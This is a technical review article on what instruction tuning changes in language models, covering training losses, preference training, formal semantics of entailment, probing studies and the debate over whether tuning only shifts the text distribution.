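# What instruction tuning changes in a language model: training distribution, truth-conditional meaning and learned representations

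## Background: pretraining, instruction tuning and truth conditions

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Pretraining teaches the network to predict general text, most of it from the web, and produces a base model. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trains the base model on instructions paired with good responses. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions.

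Researchers disagree about how deep that change goes. On one view, called the distribution argument, instruction tuning changes only which texts the model learns to predict, so whatever was true of its grasp of meaning before tuning remains true afterward. Judging this claim requires knowing how pretraining and instruction tuning each affect a model's probabilities, and having a definition of meaning precise enough to test.

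### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, its weights, to make a quantity called the loss small. For a text of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes the pretraining loss as

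$$L_{\text{pretraining}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. The average loss over that text is the cross-entropy between the text and the model.

Suppose that after the words "We spent the weekend in", 70% of the texts in a corpus continue with "Paris" and 30% with "Lyon". A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 at this point, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives Paris 0.9 and Lyon 0.1 has a slightly lower loss on the Paris texts but a much higher loss on the Lyon texts, for an average of 0.76. More generally, the cross-entropy of a model $q$ on data with distribution $p$ equals $H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. The first term depends only on the data. The second measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and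 is zero only when the two are the same. With enough data and a large enough network, training therefore pushes the model towards the conditional probabilities of its training text. Real models only approximate these probabilities, and the approximation is probably worst for rare sentences.

This loss does not reward a correct answer as such. A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), because questions often come in lists. Good textbooks also contain deliberate wrong answers followed by an explanation of the mistake (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*), so a base model that picks the wrong option and then explains why it is wrong has predicted such a textbook well.

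### Instruction tuning, step by step

To turn the question about France and the response "The capital of France is Paris." into a training example, developers place both in a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks whose turn it is. The question sits between markers that open and close the user's turn. Another marker opens the assistant's turn, the response follows, and an end marker closes the sequence. Many templates build these markers from special tokens, entries in the model's vocabulary that ordinary web text does not contain. When someone later uses the model, the software fills in the template up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

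The loss is the pretraining loss with part of the sum left out. Write $I_1, \dots, I_m$ for the tokens of the instruction, markers included, and $C_1, \dots, C_n$ for the tokens of the response. Then, in Shi's formulation,

$$L_{\text{instruction}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1, \dots, I_m, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

The question still serves as context for every prediction, but the sum excludes the question's own tokens, a practice known as loss masking. The loss increases if the model gives "Paris" a low probability after "The capital of France is", but not if it fails to predict that someone would ask about France. Masking is conventional but optional. Shi counted the loss on the instructions as well, and found that this helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples.

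This loss is also a cross-entropy, so the weekend example applies here too. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution of responses, given instructions, in the tuning data. But the formula constrains only responses that follow a templated instruction. It does not determine what the tuned model should predict in the middle of a newspaper article, or after a request unlike any in the data. Those predictions depend on the weights that training started from and how it changed them. As Chan and colleagues point out, developers select responses that carry out the instruction successfully, so, unlike in web text, the likely continuation and the correct answer are supposed to coincide.

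Pretraining uses far more text than instruction tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text. It also lists the instruction data from Tülu 3, an earlier open tuning recipe, at 1.61 billion tokens in almost two million documents, roughly 3,700 times less. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later recipes. Developers also change the weights in smaller steps during instruction tuning. For the older OLMo 2 models, according to Lambert, the peak learning rate fell from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in instruction tuning.

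### Preference training and checkable tasks

Preference training starts from comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives a response a single score, and then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. In its standard form this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximises

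$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x, y)\big) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the instruction-tuned model it began as. The second term penalises drifting away from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The best possible solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$: the old probabilities, reweighted by the scores. That is still a distribution over text, but people need never have written text with that distribution. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It widens the gap between the two, and Shi notes that it can do so while both become less probable.

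Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the learned score with a test. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, software checks the answer or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model learns from its own attempts and the test results instead of imitating supplied text. Tülu 3 used around 10,000 prompts for this stage. By Lambert's figures, the stage took 147,000 hours of processor time for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, about 5% of the time used to pretrain the underlying model, and by 2026 single experiments in the field could use 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Most current chat models have been through all of these stages, so results about "tuned" models often reflect more than instruction tuning.

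### Truth conditions and entailment

Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that treats meaning mathematically, has a narrower notion than "grasp of meaning", which is too loose to test. The truth conditions of a sentence are the set of possible situations in which it is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) gives an example with four situations, $w_0$ to $w_3$, numbered by how many cats John has. "John has at least two cats" is true in $w_2$ and $w_3$, so its truth conditions are $\{w_2, w_3\}$. The truth conditions of "John has at least one cat" are $\{w_1, w_2, w_3\}$.

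Entailment is then inclusion between sets. Writing $T(x)$ for the situations in which $x$ is true,

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff T(x) \subseteq T(y)$$

Every situation where John has at least two cats is also one where he has at least one, so the first sentence entails the second. The second doesn't entail the first, because in $w_1$ the second is true and the first is false. A text of several sentences is true in the situations where all its sentences are true. For example, if we add "John has at most two cats" to the first sentence, only $w_2$ is left.

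On this definition, you can know what a sentence means without knowing whether it is true. Someone who has never met John can still know exactly what would make "John has two cats" true. The definition leaves out tone and hints, and it gives every theorem of arithmetic the same truth conditions, since each is true in all situations. It is useful for testing language models because testers can check whether one sentence entails another.

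A corpus, though, contains only sentences, not situations. Merrill and colleagues therefore distinguish semantic relations, which hold between sets of situations, from distributional relations, which hold between probabilities of texts. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would reproduce every distributional relation, such as "more frequent than". Whether any of these relations corresponds to entailment depends on how writers choose what to say, so a change in the training distribution may not preserve meaning.

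### Looking inside a model

The network turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands. Each layer in turn revises these lists, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the current position into probabilities for the next token. A representation is a pattern in the activations that encodes some property of the input, for instance that a sentence is about cats, or that it is true.

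To look for such a pattern, researchers use a simple classifier called a probe. They run many true and false statements through the model, record the activations at one layer and one position (often the last token), and train the probe to distinguish the two groups. The probe is usually a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If it also sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information that separates true from false. But the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with truth, such as how familiar a phrase is, and the network may not use the information the probe detects.

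Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations to produce an answer. Chan and colleagues illustrate it with a syllogism. The clean prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the corrupted prompt has "All Q are C" as its second premise. Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, replace one component's activations with the stored ones, and measure how the probability of "C" changes. A large change means that the component carries something the answer depends on. Researchers can also patch activations between a base model and the tuned model made from it, because the two have the same architecture.

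### What tuning might change

Instruction tuning could change a model's output probabilities, its internal representations, or its readout, which is the computation that turns represented information into an answer. Any successful tuning changes the output probabilities. The dispute is over whether it also changes the representations, the readout, or both.

Suppose a base model does badly when asked whether having two cats entails having one, and the tuned model does well. We can't tell from the answers alone what tuning changed. It may have built a representation of entailment that the base model lacked, or it may have connected an existing representation to the words "yes" and "no". The base model may also have been able to answer already, but continued the prompt with more questions instead.

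Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 valid arguments of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 invalid ones in which the second premise was "Sam made dinner." Most of the models completed both kinds with the name that had appeared only once and the words that had followed it, so they produced both valid and invalid conclusions. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that a base model's correct conclusions can be by-products of copying, which is convincing for the outputs. But the experiment measured only completions, so the activations may still have distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones. It also didn't test tuned models on the same prompts, so it can't show what tuning would have changed.

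Instruction tuning can also strengthen the effect of components that the base model already uses. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied how models come to agree with wrong answers. It found that largely the same attention heads were involved before and after tuning, but the tuned model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

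### Base models that have already seen instructions

Many recent base models have already been trained on instruction data, so they are not the clean starting point that all such comparisons assume. Developers now often add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and tuning, which uses a smaller and better selection of text. In *Olmo 3* this stage has 100 billion tokens, of which 1.1% come from the Tülu 3 instruction data and 5% from Flan, an older collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. Worked reasoning makes up a further share. In a trial on an intermediate version of the mix, the base model averaged 50.7 on the developers' tests with the instruction and reasoning data and 48.8 without them; its mathematics scores were 48.7 and 43.1. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the midtraining mixture of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

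Other recipes remove the boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning. *FineInstructions* (2026) pretrains models on synthetic instructions and responses, and *It's All Training* (2026) adds instruction following and answer formats to the pretraining corpus. When developers keep their data private, outsiders cannot know whether the two stages were separate. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises this problem for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, whose training text may include the output of other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text.

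The chat template causes a separate problem. Olmo 3's developers kept its special tokens out of midtraining because models trained on them there emitted them in their answers. The software that extracts the answers could not process this output, and the score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. A base model may thus have seen many instructions in training and still fail on the template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The paper compares the base model on plain prompts with the tuned model on templated ones, and acknowledges that this mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the format.

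Chan and colleagues accept that the boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning is fuzzy but defend the distinction. They argue that tuning data is deliberately chosen to exclude faulty reasoning, while pretraining text is not. That fairly describes the purpose of each stage, but comparing a base model with its tuned version still may not show what instruction data changed. If their internal representations are similar, tuning may have had little effect on them, or midtraining may already have changed the base model's. Where developers release one, a copy of the model saved before any instruction data was used would help distinguish these explanations.

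## 2020 to 2022: can truth conditions be learned from text alone?

Tuning can preserve a base model's grasp of truth conditions only if pretraining produced one. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form (the text itself) has no way to learn what the text means.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers want to convey. Someone who says "Open the window" wants an actual window open. They also recognise a standing meaning, which an expression keeps from one use to the next. Truth conditions are one way of describing standing meaning, so they cover only part of Bender and Koller's account.

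Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never been on land taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting B's replies, then cuts B off and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt at building one went. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is. They argue that memorising replies wouldn't be enough, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so the octopus would need infinitely many pairs of message and reply.

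Bender and Koller repeat the argument with more realistic learners. One model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs output, and must then run a program. Another trains on English text and on photos that nobody has linked to the text, and must then count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are ridiculous, but use them to argue that the training data never connect the code to what it computes, or the words to what they refer to.

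One objection is that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the expected output. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition looks too strong, because a model that has to predict what follows "assert square(3) ==" gets a lower loss if it computes the answer, whether or not its developers equipped it to recognise unit tests.

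Bender and Koller also concede that their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on pairs of texts with labels such as "entailed", because these data specify semantic relations as well as form. An instruction-tuning example that asks whether one sentence entails another, and supplies the answer, contains the same information. So by their account, tuning could teach something that pretraining could not. The difference is less sharp in practice, since web text also includes logic exercises with answers.

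It is hard to say what behaviour would prove them wrong. They granted that their conclusion would be in doubt if translation systems trained on unpaired texts in two languages became as accurate as those trained on paired translations. But they also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. The formal work that followed avoided this difficulty by studying relations between expressions, such as equivalence and entailment, which have exact definitions.

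### Learning from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) considers the unit-test objection. Programmers mostly write assertions that pass, so a line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" is evidence about what "x = 3" does. Similarly, in ordinary language, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" equates two descriptions, and people are more likely to write it if it is true.

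To find the most that such evidence could teach, they gave an imaginary learner an assertion oracle. The learner submits two expressions $e$ and $e'$ and a context $\kappa$, the text around them, and the oracle reports whether the two have the same value there:

$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

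A corpus would at best hint at these answers, so a learner that fails with the oracle should also fail with text.

The learner succeeds if it can emulate the language's meanings. It may query the oracle while it builds a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, without access to the oracle, must then correctly determine from two of these representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value. The representations only have to support this comparison, so they don't have to resemble the true values.

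This is always possible for a strongly transparent language, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is an example, since "2+6" is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and uses the oracle to check each one, stopping at the first that equals the expression. The search always ends because the expression itself is one of the strings. The learner then represents the expression by the matching string's position in the order. If "4" is the first match for both "2+2" and "3+1", they get the same number.

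A language with variables is not transparent, since "x" may be 2 in one program and 5 in another. Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation can then be impossible. Their counterexample is a family of languages made up of short programs. Each program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether $n < M$, and then prints either leq() or True. The programs show $n$, which varies between them, but never reveal the value of $M$, which is fixed at some $m$, possibly infinity, in each language.

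Suppose $m$ is infinite, so that leq() equals True in every program. The learner makes a finite number of queries, so there is a largest $n$ among them, say 1,000. If $m$ had been 1,001, the oracle would have given the same answers, and the learner would have built the same representations. But at $n = 1{,}001$ leq() is true in one language and false in the other, so no procedure can evaluate it correctly in both languages from identical representations.

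The proof is sound, but it sets a very high standard by requiring the learner to be right for every $n$ after finitely many queries. A learner that could run the programs would fail too, because no finite number of runs can establish that $m$ is infinite. The learner lacks knowledge of $m$, which isn't obviously the same as lacking contact with the world. If $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by binary search, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the limit.

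The framework also allows an expression's value to depend only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. Truth conditions require that dependence on the world, since whether "John has two cats" is true depends on how many cats John has. Merrill and colleagues expected natural language to be harder to emulate than code for this reason, though they didn't prove it.

### What trained networks learned

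A theorem about an imaginary learner leaves open whether real networks can learn from assertions. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested this with an artificial language of logical formulas built from true (T), false (F), "and", "or" and "not", such as $(((\neg T) \lor F) \lor (\neg T))$. They generated 819.2 million training sequences of the form a=b, where a and b were formulas with the same truth value. T and F never appeared on their own, so no sequence stated outright that a formula was true.

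They trained two networks of about 87 million parameters from scratch. One was autoregressive, like OpenAI's GPT-2, and predicted each next token. The other was a masked model, like RoBERTa, and filled in missing tokens. The researchers then trained probes to decide from the activations whether two unseen formulas had the same value. They also tested the networks without a probe on the value of a single formula. They repeated everything with a non-transparent version of the language, in which the surrounding formula could invert the value of a symbol such as T. Chance accuracy is 50% in all of these tests.

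| Accuracy (%) | Autoregressive, transparent | Autoregressive, non-transparent | Masked, transparent | Masked, non-transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe that weighs all token positions | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Direct evaluation | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Probes on untrained networks stayed at chance, so the probes had not learned the logic themselves. The autoregressive network learned the transparent language almost perfectly from equations alone, which is good evidence against the broad claim that semantic relations can't be learned from form. Both networks did worse without transparency, but the size of the effect is uncertain for the autoregressive one because one of the five training runs behind its 82.5% average ended near chance. Without that run, the average would be around 90%.

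On the transparent language, the masked network gave the right value 95.4% of the time when evaluated directly, but a simple probe could not recover that value from the network's activations. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the information.

Success also depended on including trivial equations in the training data. With only sequences of the form a=b, the simple probe on the autoregressive network scored 50.5%. Adding the reversed equations, b=a, left it at 50.3%. Adding the trivial equations a=a and b=b instead raised it to 92.7%, and using both kinds gave the full 98.8%. People rarely write sentences that equate a thing with itself, so a model may learn less about meaning from natural text than from this corpus, even where the text contains many true statements.

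Wu and colleagues then studied referential opacity, one way in which English is not transparent. If Clark Kent is Superman, then "Clark Kent can fly" and "Superman can fly" have the same truth value. But "Lois believes that Superman can fly" may be true while "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is false, so swapping two names for the same person after "believes that" can change whether a sentence is true. Using probes and measures of sentence similarity, Wu and colleagues found little sign that the largest versions of BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) represented this distinction. Both models are tiny by current standards. The result concerns what they had learned, and a language's lack of transparency does not by itself make it impossible to emulate.

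### Entailment from the probabilities of texts

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), the source of the John's cats example, removed the oracle and asked what can be learned from the probabilities of texts alone. They assumed an ideal language model that assigns every text exactly its probability in the corpus. Such a model is in effect based on infinitely many observations, so their positive result doesn't contradict the 2021 impossibility proof.

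The result needs a speaker model, a formal account of how likely a writer with given beliefs is to produce each sentence. Each writer believes that some situation $w$ obtains and writes accordingly. The corpus mixes the output of writers with different beliefs, so the probability of a text $z$ is

$$p(z) = \sum_w p(w)\, p(z \mid w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of writers with belief $w$. The beliefs may be false. A writer who wrongly thinks John has two cats still uses "two" in the usual way, and the theory requires no more than that.

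The simplest writers are uniformly truthful. They choose each sentence at random, with equal probability, from those that are true in the situation they have in mind, and pay no attention to what they have already written. Take three equally common beliefs, that John has no cats, one cat or two. The available sentences are "no cats", "at least one" and "at least two", plus a stop symbol that ends the text and counts as true in every situation. Each writer then chooses the next sentence with these probabilities:

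| Believed number of cats | "No cats" | "At least one" | "At least two" | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$. Only a writer who believes in two cats can begin with "at least two", so

$$p(\text{two, one}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{27}, \qquad p(\text{two, two}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{27}$$

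After "at least two", the writer is exactly as likely to continue with "at least one" as to repeat "at least two". In the other direction, the probabilities differ:

$$p(\text{one, two}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{27}, \qquad p(\text{one, one}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{13}{108}$$

Writers who believe in one cat can say "at least one" twice but can never follow it with "at least two". They contribute to the second probability and not to the first. The theorem generalises the pattern. For uniformly truthful writers,

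$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx)$$

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $n(w)$ be the number of sentences that are true in $w$. A writer with belief $w$ produces any given pair of true sentences with probability $1/n(w)^2$. Hence

$$p(xx) = \sum_{w \in T(x)} \frac{p(w)}{n(w)^2}, \qquad p(xy) = \sum_{w \in T(x) \cap T(y)} \frac{p(w)}{n(w)^2}$$

The sum for $p(xy)$ contains the same terms as the sum for $p(xx)$, except those for situations where $x$ is true and $y$ is false. Every term is positive as long as some writers hold each belief. The sums are therefore equal only if there are no situations where $x$ is true and $y$ is false, which means that $x$ entails $y$.

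The theorem answers a narrower question than the one Bender and Koller posed. If every writer had written "coconuts" in place of "cats", all the probabilities above would be the same. A reader could learn from the corpus that whenever John has at least two of something he has at least one, but not what that thing is. An octopus that worked out every entailment in the messages could still be unable to recognise a coconut. So the theorem and the thought experiment are compatible, and someone who accepts both would conclude that a system can learn from text how truth conditions relate to each other without learning how they relate to the world.

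### Writers who avoid repeating themselves

Nobody writes like a uniformly truthful speaker, who is as happy to repeat a sentence as to add a new one. People who have just said that John has two cats seldom go on to say that he has at least one. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such habits by principles of cooperative conversation, which include telling the truth and being informative. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore proved a further theorem about Gricean speakers, who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it:

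$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big)$$

Here $c(y)$ is the cost of sentence $y$, which might depend on its length, and $\alpha$ sets how much the writer cares about being informative. $I(y \mid x; w)$ measures how much $y$ helps a listener who has already heard $x$ to identify the situation $w$. It is positive if $y$ makes the listener more confident of $w$, zero if $y$ adds nothing new, and negative if $y$ makes the listener less confident of $w$.

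With $\$$ for the stop symbol, the proposed test for entailment becomes

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Each side compares the probability of writing $y$ next with the probability of stopping. On the right, $y$ repeats what was just written and adds no information, so only the effort of producing it affects the ratio. If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ adds no information after $x$ either, and the two sides are equal.

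In the cat example, let $\alpha$ be 1, let stopping have a cost of 0, and let every other sentence have a cost of $\log 2$, which halves its weight. The listener takes each sentence literally and starts with no opinion about the number of cats. After "at least two", the writer is half as likely to add "at least one" as to stop. After "at least one", the writer is also half as likely to repeat it as to stop. The two ratios match, so the test correctly identifies that "at least two" entails "at least one". In the other direction, the ratios differ. The ratio for "at least two" is 0.5 after itself and about 0.24 after "at least one", because many of those who write "at least one" believe there is only one cat and can't truthfully add "at least two".

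The equation always holds when $x$ entails $y$, but it can also hold by accident, and a later erratum to the paper makes an exception for near-contradictions. The published proof infers equality in each situation from the equality of two averages over situations. But a sentence can be very informative in one situation and misleading in others, and the effects can cancel. Suppose $x$ leaves ten situations open, all with equal weight, and $y$ is true in just one of them. In that situation, $y$ multiplies the listener's confidence in the truth by ten, and in the other nine it reduces that confidence to zero. With $\alpha = 1$ the average factor is $(10 + 9 \cdot 0)/10 = 1$, the same as for a sentence that adds nothing. The pair therefore passes the test for entailment, although $y$ is false in nine of the ten situations.

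The theory also oversimplifies how people write. Real people repeat themselves for emphasis, or in case the listener missed something, but writers in the theory have no reason to. This turned out to matter because Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* that the test works in the opposite direction on real models.

The 2022 paper has a more general result that doesn't depend on Gricean writers. It assumes only that meaning has some effect on what people write, so that any two languages that differ in which sentences entail which also differ in the probability of at least one text. Under that assumption, some relation between text probabilities matches entailment exactly, though it may not be the equation above. This supports the idea that an ideal model's probabilities contain entailment in some form, but the proof doesn't identify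 the relation, and there may be no algorithm that computes it.

### How much text the test would need

An ideal model has exact probabilities, while a corpus supplies only counts. Most sentences of any length are so rare that even a huge corpus contains them once or never. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated how many training sentences would guarantee that scores calculated from counts came close to the true ones. For sentences of length $\ell$ in words, their bound is

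$$n \leq \frac{128 \cdot 21^{\ell + 1}}{\delta\, \epsilon^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error in the score and $\delta$ is roughly the tolerated chance of exceeding it. They set these to 1 and 0.1. The 21 comes from an estimate of how predictable English is, and it means that each additional word multiplies the required text by 21. Sentences of four words need about $10^{10}$ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had. Sentences of ten words need about $10^{17}$, or ten million times the GPT-3 corpus.

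These figures apply to someone who simply counts sentences. A neural network generalises, so it can assign a sensible probability to a sentence it has never seen, but it may not do this well enough for the entailment test. The test relies on $p(yy)$, the probability of a sentence followed immediately by itself, and informative writers hardly ever repeat a sentence this way. A bad estimate of $p(yy)$ therefore barely affects the cross-entropy, and training does little to correct it. As a result, a model can predict ordinary text extremely well and still give useless entailment scores. Wu and colleagues had to add trivial equations to their corpus for a similar reason, because their network also needed repetitions that natural text mostly lacks.

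Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen got the test to work in a miniature language. It had three situations and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of situations, and a simulated Gricean speaker produced up to ten million texts. They compared raw counts with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two, on about 1.1 million pairs of texts. If $x$ entails $y$, the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios should be zero, and on average it was much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for other pairs. The trigram model separated the two groups better than raw counts did and was less sensitive to text length. This shows that some generalisation helps, but the language was so small, and followed the theory so closely, that the result is little evidence about English.

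### A limit on recovering what a speaker intends

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, returned in August 2026 to the part of Bender and Koller's definition that the entailment theorems leave out, the speaker's intent. In their model of communication, a speaker in a context $C$ intends a meaning $M$ and produces an utterance $U$. A listener in the same context tries to recover $M$. A text-only system has to do so from $U$ alone. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy $H$, has two parts:

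$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The term $H(M \mid U, C)$ is the ambiguity that remains even for someone who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people generally understand each other. $I(M; C \mid U)$ is the information about the meaning that the context supplies and the utterance doesn't. If there are $|M|$ possible meanings, the probability $q$ of recovering the right one from any representation of the utterance satisfies

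$$q \leq 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(q)}{\log(|M| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $q$. The bound holds for the activations of any network, whatever its size or training. A related bound covers continuous meanings, such as colours, where success means coming within a set distance of the right answer.

The ceiling can be far above the accuracy any system can achieve. Suppose there are ten equally likely meanings and every utterance narrows them down to two equally likely ones. No system can then do better than 50%, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 86%.

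Cheng and Cotterell illustrated the bounds with artificial languages and two sets of human data. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can work out, and in 904,996 television subtitles they did so 20.3% of the time. The task was to identify the intended pronoun, out of twelve, from a model's activations on the subtitle. The six models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and three were vision-language models, two of them instruction-tuned. None exceeded the estimated ceiling of about 93%, and none did much better than a rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", which scored 85%. In the other task, people described one of three colour chips to a partner, and the models again stayed below the ceiling, which was 70% for the chosen distance. These ceilings follow from a theorem, so a higher score would have pointed to a faulty estimate. The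 comparison with the simple rule is more informative because it suggests that the models' extensive training could not replace the missing context.

The assumptions are narrower than the title suggests. The model covers a single utterance, with no clarifying questions, and speaker and listener share the whole context, including the earlier conversation and the physical scene. A language model reading a transcript has the earlier conversation, so part of what the listener lacks in the theorem is ordinary text. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding such context to future work. Their result limits what any learner can recover from an isolated utterance, whether it trained on text or on something else.

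It also doesn't conflict with the 2022 theorem for uniformly truthful writers, because one can know which situations a sentence allows without knowing which of them the writer had in mind. In the cat example, the intended meaning is the number of cats the writer has in mind. If the writer's first sentence is "at least one", the probability is 3/5 that this number is one and 2/5 that it is two, so the best guess is right only 60% of the time. The same text probabilities still reveal with certainty that "at least two" entails "at least one".

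Instruction tuning can't raise the 2026 ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the language, not the model. A base model and its tuned version have the same limit on any given isolated utterance, though one may come closer to it than the other.

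## 2021 to 2022: the argument that tuning only shifts the distribution of text

Instruction tuning became a standard method in 2021 and 2022, when several research groups used a modest amount of further training to change how models behaved on many tasks. The argument that tuning only shifts the distribution of text is a response to the impression that this training turns a model into a different kind of thing.

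### FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing language datasets, which they rewrote as instructions using ten templates for each. They grouped the datasets into twelve types of task and, to test the model on one type, tuned it without any dataset of that type. The tuned model, FLAN, beat OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model's prompt included worked examples. Tuning used about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion used in pretraining.

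*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes T0, a similar project by an open collaboration. Volunteers wrote varied prompts for existing datasets, and the developers used these to tune a model with 11 billion parameters. The tuned model matched or beat GPT-3, which is about sixteen times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets for types of task left out of the tuning.

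Both projects excluded natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, from tuning and then tested their models on it. Both tuned models did better than their base models, but the scores alone can't show whether tuning improved their grasp of entailment.

InstructGPT added preference training and used requests from real customers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank responses to 33,000 prompts and used another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to responses from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

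### Shanahan's argument

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London argued that tuning leaves the nature of a language model much as it was. He wanted people to be more careful with words such as "knows" and "believes". On his account, a base model only predicts which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in public text, and a tuned model is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, though a "slightly skewed" one.

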